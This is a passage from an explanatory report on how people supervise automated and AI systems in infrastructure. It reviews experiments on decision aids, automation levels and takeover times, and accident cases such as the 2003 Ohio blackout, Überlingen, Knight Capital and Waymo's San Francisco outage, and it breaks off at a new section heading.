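The tool clearly made people faster on the two easier faults. The researchers also found better "overall performance" on these, but they calculated it from recovery times, so it is not separate evidence. The tool did not significantly reduce the share of participants who failed on any fault. For the easier faults, this may only mean that few people failed in either group. For the third, each group had 21 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Even 5 failures with the tool against 11 without it would narrowly miss the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

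Colour-coding alarms by priority may have helped more than AI advice during the alarm flood. Of the first two groups, the one with colour-coded priorities failed less often on the third fault (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence, because each comparison between groups involved about 30 tests, and one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Still, an operator considering an AI tool should probably fix the alarm list first.

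The tool's effect on understanding is harder to establish. Abbas and colleagues compared 23 people without the AI with 25 who had it, although they give the total as 47 rather than 48. The AI group reported a lower workload, but only frustration, one of the six ratings in the workload score, was significantly lower. Abbas and colleagues state in the abstract that situation awareness increased, but in their detailed results the AI group scored lower. They suggest that people who work through the full procedure take longer but understand the situation better.

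That explanation fits Bainbridge's argument about following advice, but the measurement has a flaw. During each test, the researchers asked participants questions and scored their answers from 1 to 5. According to Amazu et al., they asked people without the AI which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off, but asked the AI group what the tool's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Different questions can produce different scores even if both groups understand the plant equally well. The same flaw affects another finding, that people who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions had higher situation awareness. Those people would naturally do better on questions about the suggestions.

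A smaller comparison without AI is consistent with the researchers' explanation. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, 46 participants used either paper or on-screen procedures, and those with paper had slightly better situation awareness. Faster access to instructions may leave people slightly less aware of the plant's state, whether or not AI provides them.

The researchers' notes on what participants did are at least as useful as the scores. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion and that some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow those procedures in full. Others tried to follow both at once, thought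 the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the other alarms.

These experiments cannot show whether people would have caught bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the tool's recommended settings as ideal, and participants who stayed closer to them tended to recover faster. The experiments also had no condition in which the AI ran the plant alone, so they do not answer Vaccaro and colleagues' question. Participants faced no real consequences for overheating a simulated reactor, which may affect how carefully people check advice and how willing they are to try an unfamiliar tool.

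### Remedies and their cost in time

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they don't always help people judge the AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also take operators time to read, so a grid company should ask for evidence that they improve decisions before displaying them.

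Showing the AI's confidence has a somewhat better record. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that a confidence score helped people match their trust in the AI to its reliability. This alone did not make their decisions more accurate. To improve on the AI's answer when its confidence is low, people also need information the AI lacks, such as that a storm is coming. A confidence score is quick to read, but it misleads when it is high for a wrong answer.

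Asking people to think before they accept AI advice reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so operators under pressure might look for ways around them.

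Another approach is to present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that this improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the AI compared with giving a recommendation, although people became slightly more likely to reject good help. GridOptions, the control-room tool described earlier, uses a similar idea. But the 2024 experiment did not involve a power grid, and comparing evidence for several options could take longer than checking one recommendation.

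Time pressure may change which of these remedies is best. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and found that a time limit made some forms of assistance more useful relative to others. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from those who did not. A company therefore cannot assume that a design that worked without a deadline will work when a line is overloaded. Operators might have time to form a judgement before seeing the tool's list when there is one overload, but not when there are two faults at once, so the company would have to decide beforehand when they may skip that step.

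## Experiments on people who supervise a system that acts

When a controller switches lines by itself, the operator has nothing to approve and may have nothing to do until something goes wrong. Experiments on this arrangement usually let the automation work for a while, then make it fail and measure how well the person takes over. Most used automation without machine learning, and most participants were students.

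### Recovery after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that normally follows rules written by people) and varied how much control participants kept. When the expert system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves, and low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The level of control participants had kept was a major factor in how much situation awareness they lost.

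Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the loss is a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. Neither distraction nor overload explains the loss well, because participants had no second task and their reported workload did not differ significantly between levels of automation. An operator who has watched the grid controller all afternoon might therefore be slow to find a remedy even on a quiet day.

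Keeping control of one step in an automated task may help people stay alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots in a simulator had to track a course, monitor instruments and attack targets. A computer took over only the targeting. In one condition it found and identified the target and released the weapon, and in another the pilot kept control of the release. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release, and they made the largest tracking errors when they did everything by hand. These results concern the pilots' other tasks, so they do not show whether a pilot who controls the release would notice that the computer had picked the wrong target.

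Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found a different pattern when they tested 30 people at various levels of automation, with several failures. Higher levels tended to go with better situation awareness and higher workload, and had almost no consistent relation to performance after a failure. The task and the participants can easily sway the results of a single experiment of this size.

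### From informing to choosing

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given function or extended to later stages in the sequence from gathering information to acting. The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

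| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly improved routine performance. The evidence that it worsened performance after a failure is weaker but still significant (p = 0.03). The results for workload and awareness are borderline. Two of the 12 experiments on workload found a strong increase, perhaps because monitoring a machine also takes effort.

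Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which the losses begin, and concluded that the danger is greatest when automation moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better and so recover better when the automation fails.

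This boundary falls between two kinds of advice. A tool that forecasts which lines will overload is on the safer side, but a tool that recommends a switching action is on the riskier side, even though the operator does the switching. If the finding is right, a grid company that chooses a recommender over a controller avoids only part of the problem. Having operators work out some remedies themselves would better protect their skills.

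However, the tau of −0.90 measures how consistently results follow the degree of automation, not how much worse people perform. A small but significant loss counts as much as a disastrous one, so the analysis cannot show that the loss grows sharply. The figure also seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the other four appear not to have reported recovery. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, and only one of the two found a loss of awareness. Choosing actions plausibly matters for recovery, which fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the evidence for a sudden drop at this boundary is weak.

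### Licensed nuclear operators

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Researchers dispute whether it holds for trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect of automation on that or any other measure.

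Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, under a manual condition and three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation. Workload did not follow the pattern the lumberjack effect predicts, and crews handled the failure no worse with more automation.

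Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working. Because the aid still worked, it is not surprising that it did not make crews worse at dealing with the broken valve. The awareness measure also relied on questions about how important different readings were, which a well-trained operator may be able to answer without knowing whether a particular valve is open. The crews' own ratings suggested that they did feel more out of the loop as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real effect on performance.

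The first objection seems decisive to me as a matter of design, because the dispute is about what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. But the reply does not show that the effect exists in control rooms either, and Wickens and colleagues call this an open question.

A grid company could get closer to an answer by making its own controller fail without warning in the training simulator and watching how its operators respond.

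### How long a takeover takes

Driving research has the most measurements of how quickly people take over. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself, the driver may do something else, and the car issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all in simulators. The studies measured how people responded to a handover, regardless of what kind of software was driving.

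The mean across these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because conditions differed. In one experiment, participants who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while in another, those who got a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

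Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and give examples from three experiments, including these:

| Driver and situation | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, on the phone, light traffic | 2.76 | 0.88 |
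| Young, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 | 1.24 |
| Young, reading, light traffic, low urgency | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Old, reading, light traffic, low urgency | 4.33 | 1.84 |

In the first four rows, which come from the same experiment, dense traffic delayed people by about 0.9 seconds and a phone conversation by less than 0.2. The complexity of the situation seems to have delayed them more than the conversation did, which is a concern for control rooms, where a takeover is likely to come when the grid is in an unusual state.

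Averages also hide the slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals may take much longer than the means in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with such a tail, that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply the following:

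- half of drivers take over within 2.4 seconds;
- one in 20 needs more than about 5.3 seconds;
- one in 100 needs more than about 7.4 seconds.

These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different studies. But they show why the 7 seconds allowed in many experiments could be too short for some drivers if a car allowed the same, even though the average driver needs less than half that time.

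### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is wrong, so Liang and colleagues distinguish the first physical sign of readiness, such as putting hands on the wheel, from the first conscious input. Researchers usually detect conscious input when the steering angle passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel. People take about the same time to get physically ready in different scenarios, perhaps because the response is largely a reflex.

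Even the second measure is a poor guide to whether a driver understands the situation, since a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect its quality. Researchers can measure quality by how hard drivers brake, how sharply they swerve and how close they come to the obstacle. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 seconds for recovery from a secondary task, which is ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. The two figures can both be correct, because a person may start steering long before recovering full attention.

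Fast responses can even be a bad sign. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. People with less time responded faster, but Liang and colleagues report that tight budgets also lead to overreactions and worse takeovers. More time helps up to a point. If the request comes far too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

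time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to do something useful after taking control. The researchers consider this approach promising but say it needs further research. It works only if the car can predict how long this driver will need to take over and how soon the car will reach its limits. A grid controller could similarly request help earlier when the operator is busy, but it cannot request help with an error it has not detected.

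### How far drivers can stand in for control-room staff

Takeover times measured in cars do not apply to control rooms. A driver who is unsure what to do can usually brake, whereas a grid operator may have to compare several switching actions and simulate one before acting. But operators have colleagues, procedures and specialised training, and they often have minutes to respond to an overload. Takeover times differ even between simulators and real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the mean in the meta-analysis.

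The experiments also prepare their participants unusually well. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft in which people did a memory task while the car drove at 100 kilometres an hour. The request to take over came when the car was 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision. Participants had learned about the system's limits beforehand and waited only 30 to 60 seconds in automated mode before each request. In real use, an operator may wait months for the controller's first serious mistake, and there may be no alarm when it happens.

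The pattern probably does carry over. Some takeovers will be much slower than most, other work and complicated situations will delay people, and practice and a clear signal will speed them up. Reviews of takeover models also conclude that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. The most promising of these models assume that a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to act on. If operators work the same way, they will take longer to recognise an obscure fault than a clear one, however quickly they can reach the controls.

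### Long watches and several systems

Driving research gives a less uniform picture of attention than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed earlier findings on partial automation, in which the driver still has to monitor the road. Some studies found that it made drivers' mental workload unsuitable, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

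How well people monitor an automated system seems to depend on what they do with their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who took up other tasks while using either system had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control regulates speed and distance while the driver still steers, so highly automated driving gives people more opportunity to take up other tasks. In a control room, those tasks are often legitimate work, such as planning maintenance or talking to a power station. A company that relies on an automated controller to free its operators for other work cannot also assume that they are watching it.

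One person may also have to supervise several systems. Plans for small modular nuclear reactors, for example, include control rooms where fewer staff run several units with more automation. If each system needs the operator's full attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more of five systems will need it at once about 8 per cent of the time. With ten systems, the figure is about 26 per cent. The chance would be higher in a storm, which can affect several systems at once.

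Experiments offer little guidance on how many systems one person can supervise. Two of the studies with military personnel in the 2014 meta-analysis involved drones. In one, participants supervised several drones in futuristic scenarios, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to routine performance or awareness. In the other, participants did a drone routing task outside their expertise, and their routine performance was worse with more automation. Neither study measured recovery after a failure. In research on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on whether a nuclear crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, or on whether one operator or the whole crew should handle this interaction.

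### Whether people should intervene at all

Reliable automation usually performs better than people on routine cases, so a person who intervenes may add delay and mistakes. The meta-analyses give this argument some support. In the 2014 analysis, routine performance improved with automation, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Citing research by Rieger and colleagues (2025), Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can fail to detect errors or to intervene effectively, and that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, especially when the means of control are inadequate. But they consider the conditions for effective oversight of AI poorly understood, and much of the evidence on recovery still comes from older automation.

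Average performance can be the wrong test, though, because a company may keep a supervisor mainly for failures too rare to show up in an experiment. In an invented example, a controller takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are serious errors that each do 1,000 units of harm. A supervisor prevents 4 of these errors but also interferes needlessly with 200 good actions, doing 5 units of harm each time. The supervisor therefore prevents 4,000 units of harm and causes 1,000, so the interventions are worthwhile overall even though most of them are mistaken, as in the earlier override calculation.

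An experiment with 100 of these actions would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a serious error. In the other 90 per cent, the supervisor could not improve the outcome and might make it worse. Researchers can include more errors, but that makes participants more alert than operators would be, as it did with the simulated decision aids.

A company cannot justify a supervisor simply by pointing out that a failure would be catastrophic, because the supervisor must also still catch rare errors. With the same figures, supervision is worthwhile only if the person catches at least one serious error in ten. Endsley and Kiris's findings suggest that people who have mostly watched may be slow to respond, and the studies of professionals do not establish how often control-room staff would miss such an error.

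Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms.

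## What accident investigations show

Experiments seldom include the rare failures that companies employ supervisors to handle. Accident investigators reconstruct such failures minute by minute, sometimes second by second. Two of the cases below, an Uber test car in Arizona and Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, involved machine learning. The others involved conventional software, but the people who depended on it faced many of the same problems.

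### An hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to Ohio, where the electricity company FirstEnergy used software that sounded an alarm to alert operators when important equipment went wrong. The software did not recommend or carry out any action, and it stopped working at about 14:14.

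| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody reacts |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring company phones about it at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm and do not pursue it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails as well | Computer staff get an automatic page but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The first major line fails for good | No alarm sounds |
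| 15:32 | The second fails | Power plants phone to report disturbances, and the operators think the fault is elsewhere |
| 15:41 | The third fails | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | More lines are overloaded | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line trips, and failures spread across the region | Too late to contain |

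The first three lines all short-circuited on overgrown trees while carrying no more than their emergency rating. Most of the control system still worked and collected valid measurements, so an operator could have found the failed lines by checking the screens one at a time. But nobody had a reason to do that, because the alarms were silent, as they would have been if the grid were healthy. When the neighbouring company called again at 15:19, an operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. This was an omission error like those in the cockpit experiments, except that the operators also took the lack of alarms as a reason to reject correct information from other people.

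The operators had the authority to disconnect customers. The investigators' simulations indicate that doing so around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line from tripping, though it might not have saved the third, which was already touching a tree. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, and it had not trained its operators for emergencies on a simulator. The industry's rules also allowed 30 minutes to bring the grid back within safe limits after the first line failed. The second line failed after 26 minutes, so an operator who noticed the first failure at once and used the full 30 minutes would still have been too late.

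Repairing the alarm system became harder as the afternoon went on. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. After 15:42 they discussed restarting the whole control system. An hour earlier this would have been less risky, but the operators did not yet know it was needed. Now they refused, because a restart would have left them with even less information while the grid was in danger.

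NERC set the power industry's reliability standards, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of the people and organisations involved. It does not count the failed alarm software as a cause. That seems right, since FirstEnergy could have set up its system to give a warning when the alarms stopped working. A tool that lists switching actions needs the same safeguard, because an empty list can mean either that no line is overloaded or that the tool has failed.

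### Two instructions and 36 seconds

The people at Überlingen, in southern Germany, received too many instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided there, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. TCAS only advises, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives most of the following times, and AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) gives the time of the controller's first instruction:

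| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns the Boeing crew of traffic |
| 44 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend; it tells the Tupolev to climb |
| 34 | The Boeing crew switch off the autopilot and start down |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to Zurich |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The crew had noticed the contradiction. On the cockpit recording, one of them says that the system is telling them to climb, and another says that the controller is guiding them down. They had no clear rule for choosing between the two. BFU found that the international and national regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, adds that under American rules pilots were to follow TCAS in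 such a conflict, while the international rules did not address it.

AINonline reports that the controller's conflict alarm was out of service and that he spent part of the last few minutes trying to reach another airport on a backup phone line because the main line was down. It calculates that he should have instructed the Tupolev at least 90 seconds before the collision. For years, his employer had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

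With 36 seconds left, nobody could sensibly work out whether to trust TCAS or the controller, so that had to be decided beforehand. The investigators concluded that crews must obey TCAS at once and tell the controller afterwards. Crews may not follow even a clear rule. In 2011 two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern after one crew obeyed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. This account comes from a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. A grid company that buys a recommender faces the same choice when the tool and a neighbouring control room disagree, although its operators will often have minutes to telephone.

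### Machines that act while people look for the cause

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about this function before the first crash. The crew could see the nose dropping and pull against it, but they had to work out the cause while struggling to stay in the air. Boeing had issued guidance by the second crash, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

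On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel knew that her job was to brake or steer if the car made a mistake. Street lights lit the road, but she was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. According to the board, she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. That is shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring, so a long watch does not explain the lapse.

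The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. In the driving experiments, people needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over when asked. An attentive operator might therefore have had time to act after seeing the woman through the windscreen, but hardly anyone could have responded in time to a warning issued when the software recognised the danger.

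Trading software can do damage even faster. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician at the American broker Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of the servers that sent its orders to the stock market in the summer of 2012, and nobody checked. The old code on that server could not detect when it had filled an order. On 1 August, it sent more than four million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading while trying to fill 212. The financial news site Advisor.ca puts the eventual loss at more than $460 million.

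That is about 1,500 orders a second, and the firm lost an average of more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Knight's staff could have limited the loss without understanding the fault if they had seen that something was badly wrong and stopped the server, or had software that did so. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2013), fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards and found that it had also overlooked dozens of error messages from before the market opened. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists among the controls a broker should have one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

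An automatic halt suits a broker better than a grid company. A broker can stop trading and then look for the error, but if a grid controller stops during an overload, the overload remains.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo's driverless taxis are supposed to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits for the answer, so the system has a human in the loop for that decision.

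On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic lights were dark by noon and that its cars handled the outage for the first few hours. At about 17:00 the cars' requests for human help rose far above normal and responses slowed. Some cars waited at intersections where the lights were out and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended the service at about 17:55.

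Between noon and 23:00, 829 cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

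SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait in at least one case.

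A team large enough for an ordinary day can fall behind quickly when requests surge, as the reviewer-load calculation showed. Here the power cut caused the surge by leaving hundreds of cars facing the same problem on the same evening. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker covers, so outsiders cannot judge how close to its limit the team normally works. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist interviewed by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software.

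Stopping and asking a remote worker for help is a sensible fallback for one car at a quiet crossing, but it became the hazard when a whole fleet did it. Pictures from that evening also show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a correct answer from a remote worker does not free a car that is stuck behind another one. Stanford CIS comments that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car separately.

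Waymo responded partly by having its cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and it has added an alert for sudden rises in requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that in a regionwide outage the cars need not contact remote staff at all about traffic lights that have lost power. The company describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early days. Whether dropping them makes the streets safer depends on how often remote workers would have refused, and how often those refusals would have been right.

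### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The blackout shows how little time a cascading failure can leave operators to respond, though it was not an AI failure. The first power plants disconnected at 12:32, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that both grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

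In its March 2026 final report, the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generator disconnections (ENTSO-E, 2026). Voltage rose out of control, which made more plants disconnect. The operator in the earlier time-budget example needed ten minutes. Even someone ten times faster would have used 60 of the 90 seconds, and any remedy would still have needed time to take effect.

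People could still have done useful work earlier on the day of the Iberian blackout. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that voltage in Spain became more variable from about 09:00, though without large changes until after 10:30. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* describes two phases of oscillation before the final voltage rise. In the Ohio blackout, operators similarly had an hour between the loss of the first line and the fourth, and then the grid broke apart in about six minutes. A company that wants people to prevent a cascade has to measure the time available to them from these early signs. Once plants start to disconnect, only automatic equipment can respond, using settings that engineers chose long before.

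### Comprehension, means and time

Several things went wrong in every case, so the last column of this table names the main problem and not the only one.

| Case | What the machine did | Time for a person to act | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Informed | About 60 minutes from the first lost line to the fourth | Comprehension: operators did not know the alarms had stopped |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Advised | 36 seconds from the TCAS instruction | Authority: no clear rule on whom to obey |
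| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Acted | Minutes | Comprehension: pilots had to diagnose the function in flight |
| Tempe, 2018 | Acted | 5.6 seconds from detection | Comprehension: the operator was not looking |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Acted | 45 minutes, with losses mounting throughout | Means: no automatic halt |
| San Francisco, 2025 | Asked for approval | About 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension | Time: too many requests for the reviewers |
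| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Disconnected plants automatically | Less than 90 seconds | Time: too fast for anyone |

Lack of time alone explains few of these failures. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had an hour and Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which would have been ample for someone who knew what was wrong. More time would have helped the FirstEnergy operators only if they had also learned that their alarms had failed. At 12:33, however, even operators who understood the problem perfectly would have had too little time to prevent the blackout in Madrid.

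Systems that only advise can also be dangerous. FirstEnergy's software only informed people, and its failure to alert them contributed to by far the largest failure on the list after the Iberian one. Systems that advise and systems that act differ in how the harm grows. In Ohio and at Überlingen, it came from what people did or failed to do because of the information they had. At Knight and in the 737 MAX, the machine kept adding to the damage while people tried to understand it, so they needed a way to stop it before they knew what was wrong.

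Several of the companies had also prepared badly for problems with their automated systems. Knight had no automatic way to stop its server. Waymo's cars blocked the road when they entered their safe state, and FirstEnergy could not restart its control system without its operators losing most of the information they could still see. Even an operator with good judgement could not have made up for any of this during the incident.

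### Missing successes and clear hindsight

Investigators study accidents, so we cannot learn from these cases how often oversight works. They write no report when an operator notices a dead alarm system after five minutes and calls the computer staff, or when automatic collision avoidance works. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before. Those failures caused no blackout, but we do not know whether anyone handled them well or, if so, how. Waymo's evening also looks different given the company's claim, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

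Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. Albright describes one over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people came within 35 feet of each other. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision. Seventeen months later, the same kind of conflict led to the collision at Überlingen, which killed everyone on both aircraft. If the international rules had changed after the first event, the Tupolev crew might have known which instruction to follow.

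Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Readers of the Ohio timeline know which phone calls mattered, but the operators heard those calls among others that did not. Even the neighbouring company's staff doubted their own evidence, deciding at 15:20 to treat the readings as a fluke although a technician had confirmed that the line had tripped. Remedies can also look better in hindsight. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its newer software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact, but it is easier for engineers to prevent an accident when they already know exactly how it happened.

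The documents also differ in purpose. German law bars the BFU from assigning blame. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. Waymo's filing gives the company's own account of the event and argues that its regulator does not need to adopt new safety rules in response.

A company can correct some of this by recording its own interventions, including those that went well. But the records may not show whether an intervention was needed. Waymo logs its cars' stops but says it cannot always tell whether the car needed help to proceed unless an expert reviews each stop.

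## AI systems at work in infrastructure, and what their operators report

Investigators write about systems that failed, and most public information about working systems comes from the companies that built or bought them. Because these companies choose what to publish, we can't use their accounts to judge how safe a system is. But the accounts do describe what people do when they work with these systems, and why some companies have moved from AI that advises to AI that acts.

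### A menu of switching plans

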